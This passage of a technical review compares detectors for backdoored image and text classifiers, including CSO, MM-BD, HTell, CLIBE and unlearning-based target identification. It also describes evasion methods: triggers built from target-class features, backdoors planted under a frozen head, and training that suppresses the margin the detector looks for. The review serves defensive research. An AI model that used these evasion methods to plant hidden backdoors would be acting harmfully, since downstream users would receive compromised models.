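Here $\alpha$ is positive and none of the $\gamma_i$ is negative. CSO restricts the search for each class to inputs orthogonal to all of that class's clean training images, which means that $x \cdot x_i^{(c)} = 0$ for every $i$. For a clean class, every term of the logit is then zero. For the target class, the terms for its clean images vanish as well, but the part of $\alpha b$ that is orthogonal to those images remains. If $b_\perp$ is that part, the largest logits are

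$$\max_x w_c \cdot x = 0 \qquad \max_x w_t \cdot x = \lVert b_\perp \rVert$$

Suppose a clean class has weights (0, 0, 5), with its ordinary features along the third axis. The target class has weights (3, 4, 0), where the 3 comes from its ordinary features and the 4 from the trigger.

| | Clean class | Target class |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4, 0) |
| Best input of length 1 | (0, 0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
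| Largest logit | 5 | 5 |
| Best input without the class's ordinary features | Any with 0 on the third axis | (0, 1, 0) |
| Largest logit without those features | 0 | 4 |

A detector that uses the plain maximum can't distinguish the two classes, but after orthogonalization only the target class has a positive value. The trigger's full contribution of 4 remains because it is orthogonal to the target's ordinary features. If that contribution had the same length but pointed halfway between the first two axes, only 2.83 would remain.

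The zero for clean classes depends on an assumption that is too strong. Yang and colleagues state that it holds for multi-class support vector machines and perceptrons, two classic linear methods. But the standard versions of both also subtract images of other classes from a class's weights, much as training with cross-entropy pushes down the logits of the wrong classes. If subtracting triggered images gave the clean class weights of (0, −1, 5), the class could still reach a logit of 1 without its ordinary features, with the input (0, −1, 0). The target class would still stand out, but less sharply.

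The derivation also covers only logits, not margins. A class's margin can rise because another class's logit falls. In the original example, the input (−0.6, −0.8, 0) contains none of the clean class's features, but it gives that class a margin of 5 because the target's logit drops to −5. The target's largest margin under its own constraint is 6.4, so the two classes differ much less in margin than in logit. With ten classes, the search has to lower nine other classes' logits at once, which should limit this effect.

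Exact orthogonality would also be useless for real photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values, and the 5,000 training images of a class almost certainly span that entire space, so no nonzero input is orthogonal to all of them. For neural networks, CSO therefore uses the network's internal features and replaces the orthogonality constraint with a penalty.

### The mask and the penalty

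Yang and colleagues split the network after its last convolutional layer, the last of the layers that scan an image for local patterns. Let $h(x)$ be the list of internal features at that point and $f$ the rest of the network, which turns the features into logits. The detector first learns which features matter for each class. For class $c$, it looks for a mask $\mu_c$ with one value between 0 and 1 per feature, using a small set $D_c$ of clean images from that class:

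$$\min_{\mu_c} \sum_{x \in D_c} \Big[ L\big(f(h(x) \odot \mu_c), c\big) - L\big(f(h(x) \odot (1-\mu_c)), c\big) \Big]$$

Here $\odot$ is feature-by-feature multiplication and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. The first term is small if the network still classifies the image as a deer using only the features that the mask keeps. The second term favours masks for which the network can't do this using only the features that the mask removes.

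The detector then measures how closely a candidate input $x$ resembles the class's masked features. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones. The penalty is the average over the clean images, with negative values set to zero:

$$C_c(x) = \frac{1}{|D_c|} \sum_{x' \in D_c} \max\left(0,\ \frac{h(x) \cdot (\mu_c \odot h(x'))}{\lVert h(x) \rVert \, \lVert \mu_c \odot h(x') \rVert}\right)$$

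Finally, the search maximises the margin minus the weighted penalty:

$$\max_x \big[\, m_c(x) - \lambda\, C_c(x) \,\big], \qquad \lambda = 400$$

If a clean deer image has masked features (3, 0, 0) and a candidate has features (3, 4, 0), their cosine similarity is 0.6, and the penalty cancels 240 logits of margin. A candidate with features (0, 4, 0) has a similarity of 0, so it gets no penalty. When the search ends, the detector takes the margin without the penalty as the class's statistic and applies MM-BD's outlier test to it.

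*BAN* (2024) examined the same kind of mask objective in BTI-DBF, which learns one mask for all classes, and found that nothing stops the mask from growing until it is all ones. If that happened in CSO, it would penalise every feature of a clean image, whether or not the class depends on it. Yang and colleagues got quite different detection rates with class-specific masks than with one shared mask, which suggests that the two kinds of mask did not both collapse to ones, because the rates would then have been about the same.

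### Detection with and without the penalty

The next table covers single-source-class attacks on CIFAR-10 at the low poisoning rates of the 2025 retest. The last column shows results with the class's logit in place of the margin and the penalty kept.

| | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO | Maximum logit with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models passed | 86% | 96% | 96% |
| Patch | 66% | 96% | 88% |
| Patch, mixed labels | 40% | 70% | 46% |
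| Chessboard | 32% | 78% | 78% |
| Chessboard, mixed labels | 0% | 66% | 46% |
| One pixel | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| One pixel, mixed labels | 20% | 94% | 46% |
| Blended patch | 52% | 84% | 78% |
| Blended patch, mixed labels | 12% | 78% | 72% |
| Warping | 0% | 20% | 18% |
| Input-dependent | 10% | 48% | 48% |
| Colour quantisation (Bpp) | 0% | 36% | 30% |

CSO raised the detection rate for every attack in the table and reduced false alarms. Changing the threshold alone could not have done both, so the penalty must have separated backdoored from clean models better. The improvement on clean models is less certain than the gains on attacks because it comes from only ten models, with 48 of 50 runs correct instead of 43.

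The margin did at least as well as the logit against every attack, and much better against three of the four mixed-label attacks. Correct labels may weaken the boost to the target logit, which could leave the suppression of the other classes as the main detectable effect. Only the margin measures that suppression.

When all other classes were sources, MM-BD already detected most triggers well, so there was less room for improvement. Detection rose from 30% to 76% for a clean-label attack and from 0% to 36% for Bpp, but fell from 90% to 88% for the warping trigger.

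False alarms also fell on the other datasets but remained common. MM-BD with CSO flagged clean models in 14% of runs on GTSRB traffic signs and 12% on the TinyImageNet subset. With seven source classes, the detection rate for the chessboard pattern rose from 18% to 80% on GTSRB and from 18% to 68% on TinyImageNet.

Yang and colleagues also added the penalty to Neural Cleanse and PT-RED, but the gains were smaller and less consistent. PT-RED with CSO outperformed MM-BD with CSO on the one-to-one chessboard trigger on CIFAR-10, detecting every attack with or without mixed labels. However, it also flagged 28% of clean models and used 100 clean images per class.

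A variant of CSO can detect poisoning that involves no trigger. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, trained classifiers on nine of CIFAR-10's classes and added images of the tenth under one of the nine labels, for example aeroplanes labelled as ships. The variant penalises resemblance to all known classes and searches for an input that the model still classifies confidently. Its AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.58 for MM-BD, though the comparison included only ten clean models. Penalising resemblance to each class's average features worked slightly better than comparing the input with every clean image separately, which gave 0.84.

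### How much clean data CSO needs

These gains require labeled data, whereas the main attraction of MM-BD is that it needs none. Ten images per class is only 100 images for CIFAR-10 and 430 for GTSRB, but someone has to obtain and label them. A defender who has downloaded a classifier for rare diseases or military vehicles may have no examples of some classes.

Yang and colleagues varied the number of images and the other settings on ten clean models and on models with a one-to-one patch backdoor.

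| Change from the standard setting | Clean models passed | Patch | Patch, mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (10 images, last layer, $\lambda$ = 400) | 96% | 96% | 70% |
| 1 image per class | 70% | 84% | 44% |
| 5 images per class | 92% | 96% | 68% |
| 100 images per class | 100% | 96% | 72% |
| Features from the 9th convolutional layer | 88% | 74% | 56% |
| Features from the 13th convolutional layer | 96% | 88% | 64% |
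| $\lambda$ = 100 | 84% | 70% | 44% |
| $\lambda$ = 200 | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| $\lambda$ = 800 | 90% | 96% | 68% |
| One mask for all classes | 98% | 88% | 36% |
| Negative similarities count as a reward | 96% | 70% | 32% |

Five images per class worked nearly as well as 100. With only one, the detector correctly identified fewer clean models than plain MM-BD, which uses no images. One photograph of a deer shows a single pose and background, so a search that avoids the features in that photograph can still use features of other deer.

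The clean images don't have to be perfect. With 30% of them mislabelled, detection of the ordinary patch fell only from 96% to 90%, and blurring the images or changing their colours made almost no difference. However, these images came from the original training set, which a real defender lacks. Images from another source could differ in ways that blurring does not reproduce.

Setting negative similarities to zero turned out to be important because otherwise an input scores higher when its features point away from the class's ordinary ones. At $\lambda$ = 400, a similarity of −0.1 adds as much to the score as 40 logits of margin. The search can then improve its score by making the input as unlike a deer as possible instead of finding the trigger.

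A defender inspecting an unknown model cannot use such a table to choose settings, because making one requires models already known to be backdoored or clean. Yang and colleagues used $\lambda$ = 400 and the last convolutional layer on all three datasets, with several network designs, which is some evidence that the settings transfer.

### Attacks that CSO still misses

CSO removes competing signals but cannot strengthen a weak trigger signal. If the trigger adds little margin that the search can find without source-class features, little margin remains after orthogonalization. The most direct evidence comes from mixed-label patch attacks that used about 50 mislabelled images and a varying number of correctly labelled ones.

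| Correctly labelled triggered images | Attack success rate | Detected by MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 96% |
| 25 | 94% | 76% |
| 50 | 92% | 70% |
| 100 | 87% | 62% |
| 150 | 89% | 46% |

The detection rate halved, although the attack worked almost as well as before. An attacker who can add 150 more images to a training set of 50,000 can therefore undo much of CSO's benefit. Detecting attacks on other networks was harder still. Under mixed labels, with 50 correctly labelled images, CSO detected 36% of patch attacks on VGG-16 and 20% on a vision transformer, where MM-BD had detected none.

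CSO detected the one-to-one warping attack in only 20% of runs. This attack had little collateral damage even without such additions, so its trigger probably depends on source-class features too.

The poor results on Bpp may have a different cause. CSO assumes that the trigger's features differ from the target class's intrinsic ones. Yang and colleagues checked this by measuring how closely various images resemble clean target-class images in the 17th convolutional layer, where a value of 1 would mean that the masked features point in the same direction.

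| Trigger | Source images without trigger | Source images with trigger | Target-class images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Chessboard | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| One pixel | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Blended patch | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Warping | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Clean-label | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Input-dependent | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Bpp | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Six of the triggers made images slightly less like the target class, even though the model then assigned them to it. The input-dependent and Bpp triggers more than doubled the resemblance. A penalty on the target's intrinsic features will also suppress part of such a trigger, as with the trigger halfway between the axes in the linear example. Detection still improved with more poisoning, and at a poisoning rate of 10%, CSO detected 88% of all-to-one Bpp attacks and 96% of input-dependent ones.

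How separable a trigger looks depends on the measure. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) used a similar feature mask and found prominent backdoor features in warping, input-dependent and Bpp attacks, but less prominent ones in Narcissus and in Adaptive-Blend, which blurs the internal difference between clean and poisoned images. It reports that attacks with prominent features are easier to defend against, but CSO's detection rates do not follow that ranking. CSO detected 98% of Adaptive-Blend attacks and 56% of Narcissus attacks, but only 36% of Bpp attacks at the lower poisoning rate.

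*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared the weight changes that teach a network a backdoor with those that teach it the ordinary task. For most of the 14 attacks, the two were close to orthogonal by the end of training, and existing defences were most likely to fail where they were not. This earlier result supports CSO's assumption of separability only indirectly, because orthogonal weight changes do not guarantee orthogonal features.

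### Triggers cut from target-class images

An attacker who knows about CSO could build the trigger out of the target class's own features. Yang and colleagues tested this with "dog" as the target class and a 16-by-16-pixel picture of a dog's face as the source of the trigger. For each poisoned image, they cut a random 8-by-8-pixel piece from the face and blended it into a picture from another class. They varied the blend strength from 20% to 80%.

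| Blend strength | Resemblance to target class | Attack success rate | Detected by MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 88% | 100% |
| 40% | 0.54 | 97% | 100% |
| 60% | 0.60 | 99.9% | 96% |
| 80% | 0.64 | 100% | 90% |

At 80%, the triggered images resembled the target class almost as much as real dog pictures resembled each other (0.67), but CSO still detected 90% of the backdoors. In the linear derivation, a trigger made entirely of the target class's ordinary features would leave nothing to detect.

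This may be because every piece came from the same dog's face. Real dogs vary, so the network could overfit to the exact pixels of this one, much as it overfits to an ordinary patch. The resemblance score would not reflect this, because it compares only the features that the target's mask keeps, while the search can also use the others. Cutting the pieces from many different dogs would be a harder test because it would give the network less to overfit to, but it might also weaken the attack.

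### Triggers made of words

An attacker can give a language model a trigger that means much the same as the target label. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts CSO to language models that sort texts into fixed classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. The method appends words to real reviews to find phrases that change the model's answer to the suspected target class.

Ordinary words can make a trigger hard to find because they can shift the classification more than the trigger's own words do. In a model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", appending "Effective" moved negative reviews towards "positive" more than any other single word or word fragment, while "seriously" ranked 830th. The adapted penalty measures whether a phrase shifts the model's internal features from those of negative reviews towards those of positive ones. Adding it raised "seriously" to second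 place.

Without the penalty, the search identified the right target class in at most three of ten backdoored models in any test and flagged eight to ten of the ten clean ones. With the penalty, it caught six to ten backdoored models and flagged at most two clean ones. The version without the penalty is close to MM-BD but measures differences in probability instead of logits. The best three-word phrases reached average differences of 0.999 in a backdoored model and 0.997 in a clean one, which would correspond to leads of roughly 7.6 and 6.4 logits. Softmax therefore hides part of the gap between the two models, but the gap would be modest even in logits.

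Li and colleagues choose the layer and the penalty weight without known clean models by planting their own backdoor in copies of the suspect model and keeping the settings that detect it best. The word search took about 23 hours per model on a data-centre graphics card. A faster version that adjusts the numerical representations of words took 20 minutes and was slightly less accurate.

They then trained models with triggers that express the target class. With "magnificent" as the trigger for "positive", the two versions caught eight and ten of the ten models, respectively. With "fabulous magnificent", neither caught any, although the attack always worked. This backdoor was less precise. Other words of praise, such as "outstanding", also made the models classify negative reviews as positive, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models with the "Tell me seriously" trigger.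 A filter called ONION, which removes words that make a text improbable, also found both trigger words in incoming reviews, but it lowered accuracy on clean reviews by 4%.

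## Other tests that look for the same bias toward the target class

A maximum-margin search must run altered images through the whole network many times. Other tests measure the target class's advantage directly in the final layers, or change the model's weights and check which class benefits. Most avoid searching over images, but they often need other resources, such as clean data or a collection of models already known to be clean or backdoored.

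### Outlying weights in the final layer

In most classifiers, the last layer computes each class's logit from a list of internal features $h$:

$$g_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

The simplest test uses only the weights $w_c$. Reese and colleagues describe a version that a team at the University of California, San Diego developed for attacks that work on images from any class. In many networks, the features entering the last layer cannot be negative. The trigger must make the network choose the target class whatever else the image shows, so a much wider range of features must lead to that class than to the others. Positive weights therefore accumulate in the target's row of the weight matrix, making the sum of that row unusually large.

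The team applied Dixon's Q-test, which looks for a single outlier in a small sample. It divides the gap between the largest and second-largest values by the full range:

$$Q = \frac{S_1 - S_2}{S_1 - S_K}$$

Here $S_1$ is the largest of the $K$ row sums, $S_2$ the second largest and $S_K$ the smallest. If there are ten classes, with $S_1 = 9$, $S_2 = 4$ and $S_K = 2$, then $Q$ is 5/7, or about 0.71. The usual 95% cutoff for ten values is about 0.47, so the test would flag the class with the sum of 9. The test needs no images or access to earlier layers. However, the normal spread of row sums varies between datasets and network designs, so a defender with many known clean and backdoored models can set a better cutoff.

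If every feature equalled 1, a class's logit would be its row sum plus the constant $b_c$. The test therefore resembles a maximum-logit search that evaluates only one point, and that point may be far from any features an image can produce.

Yu and colleagues tested a detector of this kind, DQ, which compares the classes' average final-layer weights and takes 0.22 milliseconds per model. In their main comparison, DQ detected 57.8% of the backdoored models, against 35.1% for MM-BD, and flagged 15.5% of the clean ones, against 19.4%. But DQ's results depended heavily on the network. On patch attacks, it detected every backdoored GoogLeNet and no backdoored PreActResNet-18. The PreActResNet-18 result fits the San Diego team's explanation, because the features entering that network's last layer can be negative. But DQ also detected only 3% of VGG-16's patch backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 45% on GTSRB,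 although VGG-16's features cannot be negative.

One reason may be that a backdoor can favour the target class without raising its average weight. If the trigger changes the features by $\delta$, the target's logit gains $(w_t - w_j) \cdot \delta$ over that of class $j$. The model can also add a constant advantage of $b_t - b_j$ on every input. Training can make the total large enough by changing a few weights or the constant $b_t$. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* therefore combines 13 indicators, including the size of a class's constant, the total energy of its weights and how much their direction differs from that of other classes' weights.

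Karayalçin and colleagues look for a connection between the last layer and the early layers of a vision transformer. They multiply each class's final-layer weights by the weight matrices of the first few layers and count the results above a threshold. A class with an outlying count may have a shortcut running from the early layers to its logit. For a warping trigger, the target class had the highest count under many combinations of settings. This happened less often for SSBA, an attack that uses a different trigger for each image.

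Two older data-free detectors run a search instead of reading the weights. DF-TND alters random-noise images and looks for a class whose logit rises abnormally. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, it detected only 7.3% of backdoored models. FreeEagle searches over the features entering the last part of the network and looks for a class whose score is an outlier. It detected 35.0%, almost the same as MM-BD, with a lower false-alarm rate (12.5%).

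The US research programme also trained classifiers to recognise backdoored models from many weight statistics at once, without looking for a favoured class. In Reese and colleagues' report, one set of these detectors had an AUROC of 0.99 on a malware-detection task, but 0.75 on object detection and 0.72 on a later malware task. Backdoors were generally harder to detect in larger models, probably because many small weight changes can add up to a backdoor without any of them standing out. The detectors also need a varied training set of clean and backdoored models, and an alarm gives no evidence of what the trigger is.

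### Feeding random features to the final layers

Head random probing, which Yu and colleagues call HTell, tests how the final layers behave instead of inspecting individual weights. It splits the network into a backbone, which turns an image into features, and a head, which turns the features into logits. It then feeds many random feature vectors directly to the head.

If a backdoor has enlarged the part of feature space that the model assigns to the target class, random vectors should land there unusually often. For $N$ random vectors $h_1, \ldots, h_N$, the method averages the softmax probability of each class:

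$$\bar{p}_c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_c(h_n)$$

The test flags the model if the largest average exceeds a cutoff, and identifies the class with that average as the target. A modest bias can be enough. In one experiment on 43 classes of traffic sign, the cutoff was 0.081, while equal treatment would give each class an average of 0.023.

The distribution of the random vectors has to suit the network. If the network's features cannot be negative, Yu and colleagues draw every value uniformly between 0 and 1. For other networks, they use a normal distribution centred on zero, with a spread based on the features that random-noise images produce. Using the wrong distribution reduced detection on EfficientNet from 96.8% to 62.5%.

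With uniform vectors and a single-layer head, random probing is closely related to the row-sum test. Each feature averages 0.5, so a class's average logit is half its row sum plus its constant $b_c$. Random probing can therefore detect an unusually large constant, which the row sum leaves out. The softmax average also depends on how much a class's logit varies, so it can reveal a class whose large positive and negative weights cancel in the row sum.

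HTell detected 99.0% of 4,850 backdoored models and flagged 2.1% of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. It also did well on several kinds of attack where MM-BD missed most of the backdoors.

| Attack | Detected by MM-BD | Detected by HTell |
|---|---|---|
| Different triggers for different groups of images (LOTUS) | 0 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Patches designed to keep clean and triggered features similar | 5 of 44 | 44 of 44 |
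| Backdoored feature extractor under a newly trained classifier | 7 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| A few flipped bits in the stored weights | 17 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Direct changes to the weights, without any data | 2 of 64 | 64 of 64 |

HTell flagged three of the 232 clean models in these tests.

To get these results, Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose HTell's type of random vector, statistic and cutoff for each network design. MM-BD's standard test doesn't need other models, although Yu and colleagues recalibrated its cutoff too. A defender facing an unfamiliar design may have no models for calibration, but HTell could still help to rank a batch of models by how suspicious they are. In collections that mixed clean and backdoored models, its average precision was 91% to 100%, where 100% means that every backdoored model ranks above every clean one.

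Yu and colleagues also tried scoring each class by the highest logit that any random vector gave it, which is closer to MM-BD's approach. This detected 83.7% of backdoors with 13.0% false alarms, compared with 99.0% and 5.2% for the average probability. Random vectors are unlikely to come near the true maximum, so these results are little evidence about how well the true maximum would work. They do suggest that, without a search for the maximum, a broad preference for the target class is easier to measure than a peak.

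### Perturbing a text classifier's weights

Searching over inputs is difficult for text, and some triggers, such as a poetic style, an unusual sentence structure or a machine-written continuation, have no fixed words to find. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the model's weights slightly to favour a suspected target class and tests whether the change also works on texts that were not used to find it.

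To use CLIBE, the defender needs full access to the weights and a general collection of texts, such as Wikipedia articles, some of which must suit the model's task. CLIBE selects texts from this collection that the suspect model classifies with high confidence, and labels them with the model's own answers. It then examines every pair of source and target classes. For a model that sorts comments into toxic and harmless, one pair would have toxic as the source and harmless as the target.

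CLIBE takes up to 80 source-class texts and adjusts one of the model's attention layers, which combine information from different words, until the model assigns these texts to the target class. It limits the size of the adjustment, since a large enough change could make any model give the same answer to everything. It also limits how many word positions the change affects directly, to keep the model from memorising the texts.

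The method then runs the altered model on the remaining source-class texts and computes the target's margin for each. In a backdoored model, the change should activate the neurons that normally respond to the trigger. Those neurons largely determine the output, so the margins should be similar across texts. In a clean model, the change should work much better on some texts than on others, so the margins should vary more.

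To measure the scatter, CLIBE sorts the margins into intervals 0.5 logits wide and computes their entropy, where $q_i$ is the share of margins in interval $i$:

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$$

CLIBE computes the entropy of the margins for every pair of classes and flags the model if the lowest is below 2.0, roughly the entropy of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The entropy is 1.04 if half the margins fall in one interval and a quarter in each of its neighbours, and 2.77 if they are spread evenly over 16 intervals. In one comparison of toxicity classifiers, the backdoored model scored 1.11 and the clean one 2.89.

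A single very large margin would be weaker evidence, because the change might just happen to suit that one text. The average margin would reflect all the texts, but an attacker could lower it by training the model to give triggered texts a probability of, for example, 0.6 instead of 0.99. Zeng and colleagues tested a related attack in which the target class's lead was set to 1, 3, 5 or 7 logits for different groups of triggered texts. The margins that CLIBE measured became smaller but stayed concentrated. CLIBE still detected more than 90% of models with style or machine-written triggers and over 70% of those with sentence-structure triggers.

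Entropy had no clear advantage against ordinary attacks. Its average detection rate on news classifiers was 91%, compared with 93% for the average margin divided by its standard deviation. Changing the models' weights mattered far more than the choice of statistic. When Zeng and colleagues measured the entropy of the unaltered models' margins, detection fell to between 3% and 38%.

They also prove a version of the idea for a small two-class network with idealised data. Under their assumptions, no small weight change can make the clean network misclassify most inputs as the target class, but some change of the same relative size can make the backdoored network do so.

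The main experiments used the language models BERT and RoBERTa on tasks with two or four classes. Averaged over 24 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, CLIBE detected 94% of backdoored models and flagged about 3% of clean ones. An adapted version of MM-BD detected 17% and flagged 7%. MM-BD's usual outlier test cannot work with two classes, because setting the largest margin aside leaves only one value to fit. Zeng and colleagues therefore used the difference between the highest and lowest class scores and chose the cutoff that worked best for MM-BD. MM-BD adapts poorly to these tasks, but this comparison is weak evidence of how it performs on images with many classes.

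### Unlearning clean data

The repair method in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* must first identify the target class, which it does by damaging the model's ordinary knowledge and checking which class the model then favours. The defender needs a small batch of correctly labelled clean images and permission to change the weights.

Training normally lowers the cross-entropy loss, but this step raises it, until the model's accuracy on clean images is close to chance. The images contain no trigger, so unlearning them should weaken the neurons for ordinary features and leave those for the backdoor largely intact. The method then averages the logarithm of each class's probability over the $m$ images and picks the class with the highest average:

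$$s(c) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p_c(x_i)$$

Because it uses the logarithm, this score, like CLIBE's entropy, favours a class to which the altered model gives a reasonable probability on every image over one with a single extreme value. A class with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.3 on two images scores −1.20, while one with 0.9 and 0.01 scores −2.36, even though its average probability is higher.

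The supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* reports that this step found the right class every time, for 11 kinds of attack on each of five combinations of network and dataset. On the two smaller datasets, the tests used each class as the target. The attacks included backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the model. There is no obvious reason to expect MM-BD to detect a dormant backdoor, since the trigger does not yet change the model's answers.

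But all the models in these tests were backdoored. The method always returns a class, even for a clean model, so it cannot be used to tell whether a model has a backdoor. To turn it into a detector, one would have to add an outlier test on the scores and measure its false-alarm rate on clean models.

Once the method has a suspected target, it retrains the model on clean images to widen the margin against that class, as in the experiment with different required gaps, with the gap set to 3 logits. It then removes the final-layer features whose weights for the target changed most and retrains briefly to restore accuracy. On CIFAR-10, using clean images equal in number to 1% of the test set, this lowered the average success rate of nine ordinary attacks from 96.8% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.0%.

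A defender without the trigger cannot measure how much it can add to the target's margin, so the choice of 3 rests on experiments.

### Which failures these tests share with MM-BD

Tests based on row sums and random probing do not search for an image, so local maxima are not a problem for them. They still require a cutoff, and some of these tests depend on the scale of the logits in a way that MM-BD does not.

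| Test | Clean data needed | Other models used for tuning | Same verdict if all logits double |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | None | None | Yes |
| Row sums with the Q-test | None | Optional | Yes |
| HTell | None | 570 | Not necessarily |
| CLIBE | Unlabelled texts | 16 | Not necessarily |
| Unlearning | Labelled images | None | Gives no verdict |

In CLIBE, doubling every margin spreads the margins over about twice as many intervals, which adds roughly 0.69 to the entropy. Halving every margin subtracts about the same amount. CLIBE could therefore miss a backdoored model with unusually large logits or flag a clean one with small logits.

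Like MM-BD, HTell's standard version is not suited to attacks that make every class a target. For these attacks, Yu and colleagues compared the whole list of averages with that of typical clean models. This detected 693 of 700 such backdoors and wrongly flagged eight of 210 clean models, but it could not identify the target classes. CLIBE examines each pair of classes separately, and it detected 89% to 100% of models containing two backdoors with different targets.

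Examining pairs should also help against attacks with one source class. Zeng and colleagues tested mixed-label attacks of this kind on news classifiers. CLIBE detected 75% of those with machine-written triggers, 96% with style triggers and 58% with sentence-structure triggers. For attacks on all classes, the rates were 98%, 98% and 85%. CLIBE therefore shares MM-BD's weakness to some extent, although MM-BD did worse, detecting at most 17% of the mixed-label models. Yu and colleagues did not test HTell on one-to-one or mixed-label attacks, and their lowest poisoning rate was 1%, ten times the rate in the hardest patch attacks on MM-BD. HTell's 99% detection rate therefore does not show that it would catch the poisoning attacks that are hardest for MM-BD to detect.

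An attacker who controls training can evade tests that examine only the final layers by training a clean model, freezing its head and planting the backdoor in the backbone. HTell detected only 10.7% of such models on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on GTSRB, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Feeding in HTell's random vectors one block earlier raised detection to 92.1% and 89.3%, but an attacker could respond by freezing that block too. MM-BD's search runs through the whole network, so a clean head does not by itself hide the backdoor. CLIBE detected 97% of backdoored models when attackers froze the layer it alters, or that layer and all later ones except the final classifier.

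None of the tests can prove that someone planted the bias they find. Zeng and colleagues ran CLIBE on 49 popular text models from Hugging Face, a public model repository, and it flagged three. Two had scores close to the cutoff and made few errors on texts with the three kinds of trigger. The third, a toxicity detector with more than 190,000 downloads in a month, scored 1.1 and misclassified 96% of the texts with machine-written continuations. Zeng and colleagues suspect a backdoor, but a model could also learn such a weakness from ordinary training data.

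## When an attacker who controls training can hide the margin

A backdoor works as long as the target class has a positive margin on triggered images. The model classifies a triggered cat as a deer whether the deer logit leads by 0.1 or by 50, so an attack can succeed without the abnormally large margin that MM-BD detects. Ordinary training produces that margin as a by-product of learning the trigger. Attackers who can only poison data sometimes escape detection, but an attacker who controls training can deliberately change what the network learns.

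Wang and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that the attacker controls training, one that holds only in a few situations, such as when an insider trains the model or a company outsources training to an attacker. However, MM-BD is for people who use models trained by others, and whoever uploads a model to a public repository may well have trained it.

### The trade-off in a linear model

In a linear model, hiding the margin seems to have a price. If the model fits every training image with a margin of at least $\tau$, the trigger of an all-to-one attack gives the target class a margin of at least $2\tau$ on its own. An attacker who wants to keep the target's maximum margin at or below $M$ must therefore accept

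$$\tau \leq \frac{M}{2}$$

provided that the trigger alone is a permitted input. If a deer with the trigger is also permitted, its margin is at least $3\tau$, and the limit drops to $M/3$.

The limit may not matter much in practice. If the other classes reach maximum margins of about 40, the target can also reach 40 without standing out, which allows a $\tau$ of up to 13. With a much tighter cap, such as $M = 6$, $\tau$ could be at most 2, and new images that differ slightly from the training images might be misclassified. The attacker could protect clean accuracy by fitting the triggered images less confidently than the clean ones, but the trigger would then fail more often on new images.

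MM-BD also compares the target only with other classes in the same model, so an attacker can hide the target by raising the other classes' margins instead. The linear derivation sets no upper limit on those margins, so it gives no reason to expect that raising them would reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained a clean model to have an inflated truck margin, and it kept its normal accuracy, which suggests that raising margins does little harm to accuracy in a deep network either.

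### Training against the detector

Wang and colleagues tested both approaches against their own detector, MM-BD. They assumed an attacker who knows how MM-BD works and fully controls training. The attacker starts with a backdoored model and continues training it on the same poisoned data, with an added penalty on the target class's maximum margin. At each step, the attacker searches for the input with the largest target margin, much as MM-BD does, and adjusts the weights to lower that margin while keeping clean images classified correctly and triggered ones classified as the target class.

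Wang and colleagues tried three penalty strengths. The target class stood out less as the penalty grew, and at the strongest setting MM-BD no longer detected the attack. Attack success and clean accuracy also fell, by amounts they call moderate. This may be because the penalty acts on everything that favours the target class, including the features of real deer.

A more elaborate version also rewards large maximum margins for all the other classes. Its model had an attack success rate of 96.0% and a clean accuracy of 88.75%, and its p-value under MM-BD was 0.34. To flag this model, a defender would have to raise the threshold from 0.05 to above 0.34, and even a perfectly calibrated test would then flag about a third of clean models. This version lost about as much accuracy as penalising the target's margin alone, but less attack success.

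Ordinary backdoored CIFAR-10 models were 91% to 92% accurate, so hiding the margin lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points. Someone who downloads the model and has no clean one to compare it with would probably not notice the drop. The result shows that an effective backdoor can pass the test, but it comes from a single model and does not show how reliably the method works. The reviewers of *MM-BD* listed "Not robust against adaptive attacks" as their first concern, and Wang and colleagues accepted the review without changes.

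It is unclear whether this training lowers the target class's true maximum margin. The penalty applies only to inputs that a gradient search finds, so training could also reduce the penalty by making the maximum harder for the search to reach. Standard MM-BD would miss the backdoor in either case. If the large margin is only hidden, a defender might still find it by searching from many more starting points.

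Making each trigger weak on its own is not enough to hide the margin. In a label-smoothed attack, the attacker poisons the data with several triggers and gives each poisoned image the target label only with a certain probability, so no single trigger is strong evidence for the target. The attacker later puts all the triggers in one image to get a confident answer. MM-BD's search can also combine the triggers, and it caught all three models that Wang and colleagues tested, one at each of three poisoning rates.

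### Whether the cost protects defenders

Wang and colleagues point to computing time as an obstacle for the attacker. Ordinary training took 35 minutes for 60 passes through the data. Penalising the target's margin took 62 minutes per pass, about 100 times as long as an ordinary pass, though one pass can be enough to evade detection. Raising the other classes' margins as well took 642 minutes per pass, about 1,100 times as long as an ordinary pass, because each step has to search for the maximum margin of all ten classes.

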